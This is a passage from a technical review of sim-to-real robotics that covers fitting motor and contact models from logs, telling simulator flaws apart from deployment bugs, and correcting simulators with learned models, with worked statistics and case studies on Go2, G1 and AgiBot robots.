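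G(ω) = e^(−iωT) / (iωJ + B),

where ω is 2π times the frequency, J the inertia, B the damping, T the delay and i the imaginary unit. The damping mostly affects the size of the response at low frequencies, and the inertia determines how quickly it falls at high ones. The delay changes only the phase. Hong and colleagues found a delay of 3 milliseconds, which shifts the response by about 2 degrees at 2 hertz but by 108 degrees at 100. A first-order lag can't imitate that, because its shift never exceeds 90 degrees.

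### Fitting a motor from its own motion

Kovalev and colleagues wanted to identify a motor without measuring its torque. They attached a metal rod to a motor with a 210:1 gearbox and sent it commands made up of randomly chosen sine waves, so the log contained slow and fast motion. They then cut the recordings into clips of N steps and looked for the parameters z that minimized

L(z) = (1/MN) · Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖W(x̂ᵢ,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)‖²,

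where j runs over M clips and i over the steps in each. The weights W determine how much errors in angle and velocity count. In the main experiments, only the angle counted, because the velocity readings were noisier.

The simulator is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the predicted motion. The optimizer can then adjust all the parameters to reduce the error, even if there are more than a thousand. With only three parameters (stiffness, damping and the inertia of the motor's rotating parts), a search without this information found an equally good fit in about the same time.

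The team tested the fits by replaying a separate 10-second recording open loop. It compared the fits with a model from a test stand, where a second motor acts as a brake and a sensor measures torque at steady speeds.

| Model | Average error in angle | Error at the tip of the rod |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fitted to test-stand data | 14.20 milliradians | 5.0 mm |
| Three parameters fitted to motion | 8.73 milliradians | 3.1 mm |
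| Neural network fitted to motion | 7.54 milliradians | 2.7 mm |

The improvement is substantial, but the test stand was at a disadvantage because its shaft had broken repeatedly at braking torques above 7 to 8 newton-metres, and the team stopped collecting data in that range. Kovalev and colleagues acknowledge that this gap probably biased the comparison.

They also tried to find the best result any motor model could achieve by letting the optimizer choose a separate torque for every time step. With one-step clips, the error was 612 milliradians, about 35 degrees, because the torques fitted the noise in the measurements. With three-step clips, the error fell to 2.86 milliradians. One-step prediction can therefore be a poor way to fit a flexible model, though it is useful for locating an error.

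When Kovalev and colleagues repeated the three-parameter fit 25 times from different starting values, the stiffness varied by less than half a percent. The search is therefore reliable, but the fitted stiffness may still differ from the motor's true stiffness. The model had no explicit delay, and they leave adding one to future work. If the real motor responds late, the fit may have compensated by distorting the other parameters, and repeating it would reproduce the same error.

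The method still helped a robot walk. The team fitted inertia, friction and damping for the motors of the miniPi, a small walking robot, and trained a policy in the adjusted simulator. Over ten runs of seven seconds each, the robot travelled 1.64 metres on average and veered by 27 degrees. With a policy trained on the simulator's default values, it travelled 1.12 metres and veered by 109 degrees. Nobody had tuned those defaults for this robot, so they are a weak baseline, but many teams start with them.

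### Choosing motions that reveal the parameters

Guessing which motions will reveal which parameters is much harder on a walking robot. SPI-Active, the method of Sobanbabu and colleagues, uses an optimizer to choose the motions. They tested it on a Go2 carrying a 4.7-kilogram payload, about a third of the robot's weight. The unknowns were the mass, centre of mass and inertia of the robot's trunk, and how far each type of motor falls short of the requested torque at high loads.

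In the first stage, the robot performed hand-designed motions and ran existing walking policies. The team replayed clips of these recordings open loop and searched for the parameters with the lowest cost:

J(θ) = Σ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ(θ)‖² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

with separate weights for the different kinds of error. The sum runs over all steps of all clips. The last term penalizes values far from the nominal ones, θ₀. An evolutionary search tested many sets of values in parallel and concentrated on the better ones.

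The second stage used these first estimates to plan a more informative recording. It relies on the Fisher information, a measure of how much a set of observations can reveal about unknown parameters. If the simulator's predictions have random errors with standard deviation σ, it is approximately

F = (1/σ²) · E[Σₜ (∂f/∂θ)(∂f/∂θ)ᵀ].

The derivative ∂f/∂θ describes how the predicted next state changes when a parameter changes slightly. The variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than F⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so the optimizer searches for motions that minimize the trace of F⁻¹.

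For example, if a log contains only the timing of a 2-hertz swing, a slightly longer delay and a slightly shorter lag cancel out. F then has no inverse, and no amount of data at that frequency will separate the delay from the lag. Adding the timing at 8 hertz makes both measurable.

A motion that is informative about the motors might also make the robot fall. The optimizer therefore chose only speeds, body tilts and gaits, which an existing policy turned into motor commands. The team also penalized plans that made the simulated robot fall. The resulting motions were faster than those from the first stage and included more pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together.

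The table shows how much each stage reduced the errors, compared with a nominal model that included the payload.

| Test on the Go2 | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted body position in new recordings | −13% | −33% |
| Forward jump | −40% | −52% |
| Turning jump | −36% | −63% |
| Following speed commands | −20% | −42% |
| Following tilt commands | −4% | −27% |

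The first stage barely helped with tilting, probably because the early motions included too little of it. Randomizing the nominal model over ranges about twice as wide helped with tilting but made the forward jump 75% worse.

The fit improved the predictions, but its parameters were not necessarily right. It raised the trunk's mass by only 2.44 kilograms, about half the payload's mass, but increased the trunk's inertia about the front-to-back (roll) axis from 0.025 to 0.391 kg·m². A compact 4.7-kilogram weight would have to sit at least 28 centimetres from that axis to add so much inertia. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect overfitting, or parameters that compensated for one another because the robot still hadn't rolled and pitched enough. The penalty for departing from the nominal values may also have kept the mass estimate low.

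A simulator fit can mislead engineers who use it to explain a failure. A heavier trunk or a weaker motor may give the best fit even when the real fault is elsewhere. Fisher information also can't reveal an effect the simulator leaves out. If the simulator doesn't model the battery, nothing in the optimization favors a motion that drains it.

### Comparing runs without lining them up

The clips used by Sobanbabu and colleagues start from a measured body position, which requires motion capture. Dao and Fern (2026) avoid this in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*. They run the same policy closed-loop on the robot and in the simulator with the same speed commands, then compare how often each joint takes each angle. The comparison ignores when each measurement occurred, so the two runs don't need to start from the same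 state.

For each joint, they sort the n simulated values and the n real ones from lowest to highest and compare them in that order:

W = (1/n) · Σᵢ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|.

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of numbers is the average distance one would have to move the values in one set to turn it into the other. Dao and Fern calculate it for joint angles, joint velocities and the policy's actions, average each over the joints, and add the three results.

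If a real knee swings 10 degrees to either side and the simulated knee makes the same motion half a cycle later, a moment-by-moment comparison gives an average error of 12.7 degrees, but W is zero. Zero is correct if the motions differ only in when they started. However, W would also be zero if the simulated robot went through the same positions at the same speeds in a physically impossible order, so the method relies on velocities and actions to preserve some information about the dynamics.

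To test this, Dao and Fern used a second simulator in place of the robot and gave it known values of joint friction and rotor inertia. They added random torques to its motors and shifted the logs by 20 to 100 milliseconds. The table gives the average error in the recovered values.

| Random torque (standard deviation) | Moment by moment, with body position | Moment by moment, joints and actions only | Distributions of joints and actions |
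|---|---|---|---|
| 1 newton-metre | 7.3% | 15.2% | 8.0% |
| 2.5 newton-metres | 15.6% | 40.7% | 8.3% |
| 5 newton-metres | 37.8% | 86.3% | 18.7% |

Without noise or time shifts, the moment-by-moment comparisons recovered every value almost exactly, while comparing distributions gave a calf friction of 0.116 instead of 0.1. Ignoring time therefore loses some accuracy on clean, aligned data but helps when the data are noisy or badly aligned, as hardware logs often are.

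On a real Go2, the method needed 64 runs of four seconds each, a little over four minutes of data. In one experiment, the team tied a spring to the robot's right rear leg without measuring its stiffness. The original policy drifted by more than 2 metres in some directions and failed when told to walk to one side. Dao and Fern used the logs to fit a small network that adds torque to the simulated joint, one of several kinds of learned correction, and trained the policy further. The new policy could walk in every direction and drifted by about half a metre at most.

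In another experiment, the Go2 walked on its hind legs. When told to walk sideways, it drifted forward by 1.2 metres before the adjustment and 0.2 metres after it. When it turned on the spot, a few of the smaller errors grew. Dao and Fern measured the distances by hand, to within about 5 centimetres, and report one value per command, so the large improvements are more convincing than the small changes.

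The method did not work on Digit, an Agility Robotics humanoid that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. The logs contained no successful backward steps to compare, and the search couldn't find parameters that reproduced the falls. Dao and Fern also warn that a search can match logs full of falls by making the simulator so bad that the robot falls for some unrelated reason.

This seriously limits investigations of exploits, because the most interesting logs often end in a fall. One-step prediction still works on the moments before the fall if the team has measured the body's state. The team can use it to detect that a foot began to slip, for instance, without reproducing the chaotic motion that followed.

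### Searching for a start that makes the replay succeed

Small errors in the starting positions of the objects a robot handles can ruin a replay, even if the robot itself is stable. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,525 demonstrations of a person steering a two-armed robot through seven tasks, such as stacking blocks or covering a ball with a cup. They logged commanded and measured joint angles 60 times a second and camera images 30 times a second. They then replayed the commands in a simulator to create training data for simulated versions of six policies.

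The software uses the first image to estimate where each object started. If the replay fails from there, the software shifts the objects at random by up to 1 centimetre along each side of the table, turns them by any angle, and replays the same commands. It stops at the first success or after eight attempts. On average, this produced a successful replay for 97.8% of the demonstrations. The lowest rate was 93.3%, for stacking blocks.

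Such a search can hide a physics error. Suppose the robot knocks a block forward at 0.5 metres a second and lets it slide to a stop. The block travels

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its initial speed and μ the friction coefficient. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the block slides 3.2 centimetres. In a simulator with a coefficient of 0.5, it slides only 2.5. The search can make up for this by starting the simulated block about 6 millimetres further forward, well within the permitted centimetre. The block then stops in the right place, and the replay counts as a success although the friction is 25% too high.

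Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in eight would be 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and a p of only 38% would produce a rate of 97.8%. The true rate for first attempts was probably higher, because they start from the best estimate, but 97.8% does not measure how often a single attempt reproduces a recording. Choosing the most favourable of eight starts overstates the simulator's accuracy, much as choosing the highest-scoring policy overstates that policy's performance.

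In R2S-Eval, Wang and colleagues left the friction of every object at the simulator's default of 0.5. Before the automatic search, they also adjusted the starting positions by hand for each task to compensate for small systematic differences between replays and recordings. They list the simulator's dynamics among the possible causes of these differences, so the adjusted positions may well compensate for some of the physics error.

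That can be acceptable because their purpose is to rank policies, not to diagnose the simulator. Over 42 combinations of policy and task, success rates in simulation and on the robot differed by an average of only 2.1 percentage points. But the robot ran versions of each policy trained on real data, while the simulator ran versions trained on replayed data, so this doesn't show that a single policy would behave alike in both.

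The agreement is also closer than 20 real runs per combination would normally produce. For the three stronger policies, the reported average difference is 2.5 points, but chance alone should produce about 9 even if the true success rates were identical. The runs may have varied less than runs from independent random starts would, which makes the result hard to interpret.

A team can adjust a block's starting position until the replay succeeds without losing the evidence of a physics error, as long as it reports how many replays succeed on the first attempt and saves the shift that each of the others needed. If the only problem is random error in the camera's estimates, these shifts should scatter around zero. If blocks consistently have to start further forward, either the camera calibration or the simulated friction is wrong. The team could find out which by placing a few blocks against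 a fixed stop, so that their true positions are known.

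## Telling a simulator flaw from other causes of failure

If replayed blocks keep coming to rest in the wrong place, the simulated friction may be wrong, but so may the camera calibration. A mismatch between a log and a replay gives the team only a suspect. To find out whether a simulator flaw caused a hardware failure, and whether the policy was exploiting it, the team can go through four steps:

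1. Compare the inputs that the robot's software gives the policy with those that the training code produces from the same sensor readings. They have to agree number by number.
2. Put the suspected real-world effect, such as a slippery floor or a slow motor, into the simulator and run the unchanged policy there. If the suspicion is right, the policy should fail as it did on the robot.
3. Remove the error that the policy may be exploiting. See how far its simulated score falls, compared with the score of a policy that trained without the error.
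4. Retrain in the corrected simulator, change nothing else, and repeat the hardware trial.

Checking the inputs first makes sense because it is quick and an input fault can look like almost any physical fault. UniLab's *Sim-to-Real Troubleshooting*, a guide for users of a robot-training toolkit, lists three usual causes when a policy succeeds in simulation but falls immediately on hardware: joints in the wrong order, commands in the wrong units, or inputs in the wrong layout. The guide gives no figures to support this, but a team can rule out all three in an afternoon.

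Other symptoms are more ambiguous. UniLab suggests that a joint may buzz because of higher controller gains, a longer delay, or noisier speed readings than in training. Wrong gains are usually a deployment fault, while the other two are simulator errors. To investigate any of these causes, the team needs a log of the whole run, the training settings, and a list of code changes since training.

### An exploit or a fragile policy?

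Reproducing a failure in the simulator shows that the policy can't cope with some real-world effect, but not that training favoured the behaviour because the effect was missing. Correcting the simulator's error distinguishes an exploit from fragility only if the team has a second policy for comparison.

Suppose policy A slips on a real floor, and the team finds that the simulated floor had too much grip. The team then trains policy B with the same reward and the correct grip, and scores both policies on both simulated floors. The table shows two possible results for A.

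| | Too much grip | Correct grip |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, if it exploits the grip | 100 | 40 |
| Policy A, if it is merely fragile | 85 | 40 |
| Policy B | 85 | 80 |

If A scores 100, it beats B only while the error is in place, so the error favored A's gait during training. If A scores 85, its gait depends on the extra grip but doesn't score any higher because of it, and training could equally have produced B's gait. A's score collapses on the corrected floor in both cases, so the collapse alone can't distinguish them. The team should also train several policies of each kind, since two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can end several points apart.

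A team can also move the policy to a different simulator. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, policies that almost never fell in a learned simulator fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional one. A change this large can reveal an exploit, but it doesn't show which simulator error the policy exploited.

Sometimes removing a simulator error raises a policy's score. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the ejected objects in their benchmarks to a fixed threshold in PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. The threshold made the engine calculate an overlap of about 2 centimetres between an object and the thin wall of its container when the two weren't touching. After the repair, the ranking of five models in simulation followed their ranking on a real robot. The policies had been losing points to this error, so they can't have been exploiting it.

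### Debugging the AgiBot X2

The AgiBot port by Claude Opus and colleagues shows how easily a team can settle on the wrong explanation for a failure. The team trained its policy in one simulator, IsaacLab, and tested it in another, MuJoCo, before using the robot. The policy did acceptably in MuJoCo after about 2,000 training iterations but failed there completely by the end of this first round of training, at about 16,000 iterations, so the team never ran it on the robot.

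AgiBot supplies several files that describe the robot. The team had trained with one that models each foot as a single mesh, while the MuJoCo version has a cluster of small spheres under each sole. The team first tried to close the gap by softening the contacts in MuJoCo, but this didn't work. It then copied features of the MuJoCo setup into IsaacLab to see which would make the policy fail there.

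The table gives the share of each motion that the robot completed, averaged over 15 motions, for three versions of the policy saved during training. All rows except the first have random variation and sensor noise switched off.

| Change in IsaacLab | 2,000 iterations | 6,000 iterations | 16,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| No variation or noise | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
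| Joint friction | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sphere feet | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| MuJoCo's joint control, with stiffer ankles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Joint friction, sphere feet and joint control | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Changing the foot shape was the only single change that reproduced the failure. With the last version of the policy, it reduced progress from 1.00 to 0.49, while the other changes had no effect. This is good evidence that the policy didn't work with the other foot shape, but because the experiment compares two simulators, it can't show which foot model is closer to the real foot on a real floor. It also doesn't establish that the policy exploited its simulator, which would require a comparison with a policy trained on sphere feet.

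The report is unreviewed, and its text doesn't always match its numbers. With sphere feet, the earliest version completed less of each motion than the last version and fell in 93% of motions, compared with 67% for the last. Yet the text describes the last version as the worst of the three, in line with the decline seen in MuJoCo. A steady decline would have suggested that longer training was making the policy more dependent on the mesh feet.

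The team trained the policy for another 2,000 iterations with sphere feet, after which it stayed up roughly twice as long in MuJoCo before falling. The team concluded that the feet accounted for nearly all of the problem.

Then it found a fault in the deployment software. The policy receives the desired heading as six numbers, and the software had been supplying them in the wrong order. On one walking clip, the robot's heading error reached 179.9 degrees within half a second, so it was walking in almost the opposite direction. Correcting the order took one line of code and no retraining. The largest heading error over the first five seconds dropped to 8.8 degrees, and a policy that had kept the robot upright for 2.22 seconds now kept it upright for 12.24.

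Claude Opus and colleagues withdrew their first explanation. They now attribute most of the gap that remained after the foot correction to the input order, and think the extra training had partly compensated for it. The IsaacLab experiment is still valid, because the fault was in the deployment software. The experiment had shown that the foot shape could make the policy fail, and the team had concluded from this that the foot shape was why it had failed.

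### Why averages missed the wrong order

The six numbers are the first two columns of a rotation matrix, a 3-by-3 table that describes an orientation. For a turn by an angle ψ about the vertical axis, these columns are (cos ψ, sin ψ, 0) and (−sin ψ, cos ψ, 0). The training code read them row by row, while the deployment software read one column after the other:

training: (cos ψ, −sin ψ, sin ψ, cos ψ, 0, 0)

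deployment: (cos ψ, sin ψ, 0, −sin ψ, cos ψ, 0).

When the desired heading is straight ahead, ψ is zero and the lists become (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Both have an average of 1/3, a largest value of 1 and a Euclidean length of √2, so any check that compares only these figures will pass. Comparing the lists position by position shows an error of 1 in both the fourth and fifth places.

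The report goes further and claims that root-mean-square and maximum distances between the lists are also blind to the order. That is wrong if the check subtracts one list from the other before summarizing, because the largest difference here is 1. Averaging the differences can still bury the fault, though. If the heading is part of a list of 1,000 inputs and all the others agree, the root-mean-square difference is

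√(2/1000) = 0.045,

which would pass a tolerance of 0.05.

Even a comparison by position can miss a fault, depending on what the robot is doing at the time. When a robot stands symmetrically, for example, both knees have the same angle, so swapping their values changes nothing. It's safer to use a recorded pose in which every joint has a different angle, and to include movement. In the AgiBot tests, standing motions had hidden the heading fault because they hardly depend on the heading input.

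The comparison also has to cover the whole path from sensor readings to motor commands. The AgiBot team had checked its exported network and its input software separately, and both matched the training code to within about a millionth. But a converter between them put the inputs in the wrong order, and the commands were off by several radians. Errors can also arise after the network. If training multiplied each output by 0.25 to get an angle and the robot's software omits this step, it will command every joint to move four times as far as it should.

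### Four classes of failure

Claude Opus and colleagues sort the failures they met into four classes, each with its own remedy.

| Class | Example from the port | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Heading numbers in the wrong order | Compare every input with a stored reference |
| Physics divergence | Contact between foot and floor differs | Test the parts without a policy |
| Handoff | Two controllers command the same motors | Confirm which controller is active before switching |
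| Tuning | A clamp or filter changes the policy's movements | Vary one setting at a time |

The classes are useful for deciding what to check, but they overlap more than the report suggests. The foot mismatch was a bug, caused by someone choosing the wrong file, but it appeared as a physics divergence. Handoff failures can also look like tuning problems. When the AgiBot software moved the joints to a standing pose and changed their stiffness at the same time, the limbs shook and the motors whirred. Changing the stiffness only at the end of the movement solved this.

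Physics divergence covers both exploits and ordinary model errors, so a team that puts a failure in this class still has to remove the error and compare scores to tell which it is. Reward exploits fit none of the classes, since they occur even when the software and the physics are correct. According to the report, tuning can also hide the other kinds of failure. For instance, stiffer joints might stop a robot from trembling while its inputs remain in the wrong order.

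### Confirming a cause on the robot

The AgiBot team made all its hardware recordings with a robot on a gantry, so they can't confirm the correction to the feet. Shehata's dancing Unitree G1 is a more direct example of a simulator flaw that was identified, corrected and tested on the robot.

The dance policy received an estimate of the robot's position. In simulation, this estimate jittered around the true value. On the real robot it also drifted, so it could be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Jitter largely cancels out over many steps, but a policy that relies on a drifting estimate will keep moving to correct an error that doesn't exist. As a result, the real robot wandered sideways and sometimes fell.

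Shehata added drift to the simulated position estimate and trained the policy for another 10,000 iterations. The earlier policy had finished the dance only on a foam mat, with someone steadying the robot by hand. The new one danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope, and visibly corrected its position less. Its simulated reward was lower, 35.4 compared with 40.3, because it had learned to rely less on the position estimate and strayed more than half a metre from its target position.

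The result supports drift as a cause, but the floors in the comparison weren't matched, a weakness that Shehata partly acknowledges. Foam caused falls in every version of the policy, so the mat may be one reason the earlier version needed a steadying hand. The extra training is a less likely explanation, since the previous 45,000 iterations had barely changed the simulated results.

Later versions, trained without the drift, completed the whole dance after changes to the choreography. They may have kept some of the behaviour their predecessor learned from the drift. One of them ended a 9.7-minute performance about 1.5 metres behind its starting point, as one would expect if it followed a drifting estimate. Shehata says the first thing to test is switching the drift back on.

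It's also unclear whether the earlier policy exploited the simulator or was merely fragile. Scoring both policies in simulation, with and without drift in the estimate, would help settle this. If the earlier policy scored higher only without drift, training had favoured it because of the flaw.

### How much a reproduced failure proves

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) turns the second step of the test into a formal rule. In this benchmark, AI models design small robots from toy-style bricks and motors to cross obstacles, and people then build and film the robots. If a robot crosses in simulation but fails on the real course, the model that designed it watches the film and may correct its copy of the simulator. The benchmark accepts a correction only if the failed design then fails in simulation, as it did on film. A correction can change at most two parameters and add one,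 which makes it harder to force the simulation to match the film.

In one case, a robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the simulator's friction coefficient for hard plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then got stuck too. A new design with leg-like wheels, driven through worm gears, crossed the bumps both in the corrected simulation and on the real course.

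The new robot's success is weak evidence that the friction value was right, because a better mechanism might have crossed at either value. On the two easier levels of the three-level benchmark, one round of corrections and redesigns reduced real failures from 18 to 5. Nehme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the redesigns. They didn't measure how much the simulator corrections contributed or check each correction against films of other robots. The robots ran fixed programs without sensors, so none had a learned policy that could exploit the simulator.

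A reproduced failure proves little if many different changes would have produced one. Suppose a team gives its suspect a 30% chance of being the true cause. If it is, the changed simulator has a 90% chance of making the policy fall. But the policy may be so close to falling that a wrong change would also topple it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a simulated fall then raises the probability only to

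(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%.

The team can require the simulated robot not only to fall but to slip on the same foot and at the same point in its stride as the real one. Suppose a correct change to the simulator would produce this match 70% of the time and a wrong change only 10%. If the change had a 30% chance of being correct beforehand, a match raises that to 75%. The changed simulator should also still predict the runs in which the real robot succeeded, since a simulated floor so slippery that every robot falls would reproduce any log that ends in a fall.

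### Several causes at once

The two main AgiBot faults affected each other. The report gives survival times for four combinations, apparently on the same walking clip.

| Training | Wrong input order | Correct input order |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh feet only | 2.22 s | 12.24 s |
| Further training on sphere feet | At most 3.8 s | Whole clip |

With the wrong input order, correcting the feet gained less than two seconds, and a team might have abandoned the correction as useless. With the right order, the robot fell without the correction and completed the clip with it. The benefit of correcting one fault can therefore depend on whether another is still present.

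One fault can also hide another. In the IsaacLab experiment, the last version of the policy completed 49% of each motion with sphere feet alone but 63% with all three changes. Claude Opus and colleagues conclude that MuJoCo's joint control partly masked the problem with the feet. The evidence is modest because the test covered only 15 motions, and the policy fell in two thirds of them in both setups.

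Testing one change at a time can miss two causes that are harmful only together. Suppose a policy can tolerate a delay of 25 milliseconds, a filter adds 20, and slow messages add 10. The robot stays up with either delay alone but falls with both. A team that adds the delays to the simulator separately will see no fall. If it adds all the suspected causes and then removes them one at a time, it will see that removing either delay prevents the fall. The AgiBot experiment tested single changes and the full set, but not the full set without sphere feet, which would have been a useful check. Three suspected causes have only eight combinations, so a team can usually simulate them all.

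If the team corrects the friction, changes the reward and replaces a worn joint before retraining, a better result in the final hardware trial won't show which changes helped. Kovalev and colleagues kept the reward and training settings the same for both of their walking policies and changed only the motor model, so the difference in their performance on the robot is much easier to interpret.

### Failures that come and go

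An intermittent failure may look random but still have a specific cause. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy fitted too closely to its simulator can fail unpredictably after tiny changes in its starting conditions. Battery voltage also varies, so the same jump may succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon.

The input comparison has to cover the entire failed run. If a message arrives late in one run out of twenty, the policy will act on an old sensor reading in that run, and a check at start-up will miss the problem. The team should pass the raw readings from the log through the training code and compare the result with what the policy actually received at each step. For a recurrent policy such as the drone's, the comparison should include the policy's memory.

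Sorting the logs into failures and successes can also narrow the search. Suppose a humanoid's motors cut out during some flips but not others. The mechanical power of a joint is

P = τ · ω,

where τ is its torque and ω its speed of rotation. P is negative when the motor brakes a moving limb. A joint that brakes with 40 newton-metres while turning at 10 radians a second has a power of −400 watts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, explain that such braking can trigger a robot's overcurrent protection, and that standard training doesn't regulate it. If the cut-outs coincide with large negative values of P, braking is a better suspect than the limit on forward torque, and the team can add the missing protection to the simulator.

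The simulator should then reproduce the failure about as often as it occurs on the robot. This requirement is loose when there are few trials. Three failures in 20 real runs are compatible with any failure rate from about 3% to 38%, so simulated failure rates of 10% and 33% would both pass. It's more informative to check whether the simulated failures happen under the same conditions as the real ones, such as a low battery.

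Confirming a fix for an intermittent failure can take many runs. If the robot failed in three of 20 runs before the fix and in none of 20 afterwards, the fix may still have done nothing. Even if it had no effect, chance would put all three failures in the first group about 12% of the time. Bringing this below 5% would take 33 clean runs after the fix. The team should also run the old and new policies in random order, because if it runs all the old ones first, a fresh battery or a cooler room could make the new policy appear to have fixed the failure.

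## Correcting the simulator and testing again

Once a team has confirmed that a simulator flaw caused a failure, it can correct the flaw directly, train a neural network to compensate for it, or continue training the policy on the robot.

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a parameter | The simulator's equations already include the faulty effect | The new value makes up for some other flaw |
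| Learn a correction from logs | The form of the error is unknown, but the robot can safely make the motions that reveal it | The correction is wrong for motions outside the logs |
| Learn on the robot | Nobody can model the effect well, and failures are cheap | Damage, too little data, misleading reward sensors |

A corrected parameter has a physical meaning, so someone can check it with a scale or a torque sensor, and it should also hold for motions the robot hasn't tried. But *World Translation* (2026) points out that system identification can only adjust what the simulator already models.

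A network can learn to correct a simulator without anyone identifying what the simulator leaves out. Some networks correct the state the simulator calculates. Others adjust the commands sent to the simulator, which then computes the motion with its own equations. Dao and Fern describe two versions of the second approach. One adjusts the command each time the policy acts. The other adjusts it at every simulation step, a much shorter interval, and can therefore represent faster motor effects.

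### Matching the simulator to the robot with ASAP

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used a learned correction to improve athletic movements that a Unitree G1 humanoid copied from videos of people. The method has five steps:

1. A policy learns in simulation to follow a reference motion, such as a kick.
2. The robot performs the motion. Motion capture and the robot's own sensors record its state, and the software records the policy's commands.
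3. The simulator starts from recorded states and replays the commands. A second network, the delta action model, adds an adjustment to each one. Reinforcement learning rewards this network for bringing the simulated motion close to the recorded one, and for keeping its adjustments small.
4. The team freezes the delta action model, leaves it in the simulator, and trains the original policy further with the same reward as before.
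5. The new policy runs on the robot without the delta action model.

In the corrected simulator, the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ + Δ(sₜ, aₜ)),

where f is the original simulator, aₜ the policy's command and Δ the learned adjustment. Suppose a real joint moves only 80% as far as the simulated one for the same command. The delta action model learns to take 20% off each command, which makes the simulated joint equally weak. To get the movement it needs, the policy learns to ask for 25% more, and on the robot 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If the delta action model stayed on during deployment, it would weaken the command a second time.

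Correcting the simulator can remove the advantage of an exploit. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that can jump in simulation only because the simulated motors are too strong. The delta action model reduces the leg commands until the simulated jump fails too, so further training no longer rewards it.

On the real G1, the team compared policies before and after fine-tuning on two motions: a kick and the "Silencer", a basketball celebration that involves balancing on one leg. The recordings used to train the correction included the kick but not the Silencer.

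| Average position error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kick, in the room | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm |
| Kick, relative to the robot's base | 43.5 mm | 40.1 mm |
| Silencer, in the room | 159 mm | 112 mm |
| Silencer, relative to the robot's base | 55.3 mm | 47.5 mm |

These errors fell by 8% to 30%. The paper claims reductions of up to 52.7% in its conclusion, well above any in the table. The larger improvement on the Silencer is encouraging because the correction had not been trained on that motion, but two motions are a small sample.

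The fine-tuned policies had also trained for longer, which could explain part of the gain. Gao and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the robot to test a related explanation, that the learned correction helps only by making the policy robust to noise. Policies fine-tuned with random noise added to their commands had an average error of 150 mm at best according to the text, or 173 mm according to a figure caption. With the learned correction, the error was 126 mm, lower than both figures, which suggests that the correction did more than add robustness to noise.

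Collecting the hardware data overheated the motors and broke two G1 robots. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. The policy could still exploit any errors in the simulated hips and knees.

### Learning from 6.5 minutes of walking

*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also corrected the commands of a simulated G1, but used only 6.5 minutes of walking and no motion capture. The main problem was how to start each replay. In a simulator with soft contacts, the feet have to sink slightly into the floor before it pushes back hard enough to support the robot. Raising the robot by 2 millimetres roughly halves that force. A network trained from such a start would learn to make up for the missing support, even if the simulated motors were perfect.

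The team therefore trained other networks to estimate, from the joint and motion sensors, how deep the simulated feet should be. It tested the idea between two simulators with known differences. When the correction learned from replays that started with the networks' estimates, the resulting policies stayed up for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs, compared with 49.8% when the replays started with a simpler estimate.

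On the robot, a running policy trained with the correction used 20% less torque than one trained without it, at similar speeds. If the reduction were the same at every moment, the motors would produce 36% less heat. A policy for pushing and pulling with a set force had 43% less error.

The jumping experiment is the most relevant to simulator exploits. Policies trained with and without the correction first learned to copy a reference jump, and both worked on the robot. The team then trained each one further to jump higher. After that, the policy from the uncorrected simulator failed on landing, while the policy from the corrected simulator jumped higher and landed stably, even when someone pushed the robot. Fey and colleagues call this consistent with a policy exploiting errors in the motor model. Their explanation is supported by the fact that the failure appeared only after the further training.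 But a higher jump is also harder to land, so the policy may just have been fragile. Scoring both policies in both simulators would help distinguish these explanations.

The correction transferred from walking to running and jumping probably because the team restricted it. For each joint, the network receives only the gap between commanded and actual angle and the joint's speed, over the last 60 milliseconds. Joints with the same type of motor share a network, and the simulator still calculates gravity, contact and the motion of the body. These restrictions give the network fewer ways to produce impossible physics, but they also prevent it from representing motor temperature, so a policy could still learn a movement that works only when the motors are cool.

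### How a corrected simulator invites new exploits

A correction that is accurate for every recorded motion can still be badly wrong for the next policy. Suppose a real knee motor delivers 95% of the torque a policy commands, but never more than 50 newton-metres. If the commands never exceed 40 newton-metres while the robot walks, the log will not show the limit, and the network may learn simply to reduce every command by 5%. A jumping policy that commands 80 newton-metres then gets 76 in the corrected simulator but only 50 on the robot. Training in that simulator will favour jumps that rely on the extra 26 newton-metres, which the real motor cannot deliver.

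Gao and colleagues found in one comparison that better predictions can come with worse policies. They trained a network to correct the simulator's output instead of its input, again using a second simulator as the "real" robot. The network reduced the position error over one second of replayed motion from 80.8 to 68.1 mm. But on the hardest motions, policies fine-tuned with it succeeded in 66.7% of tests, while policies without any correction succeeded in all of them.

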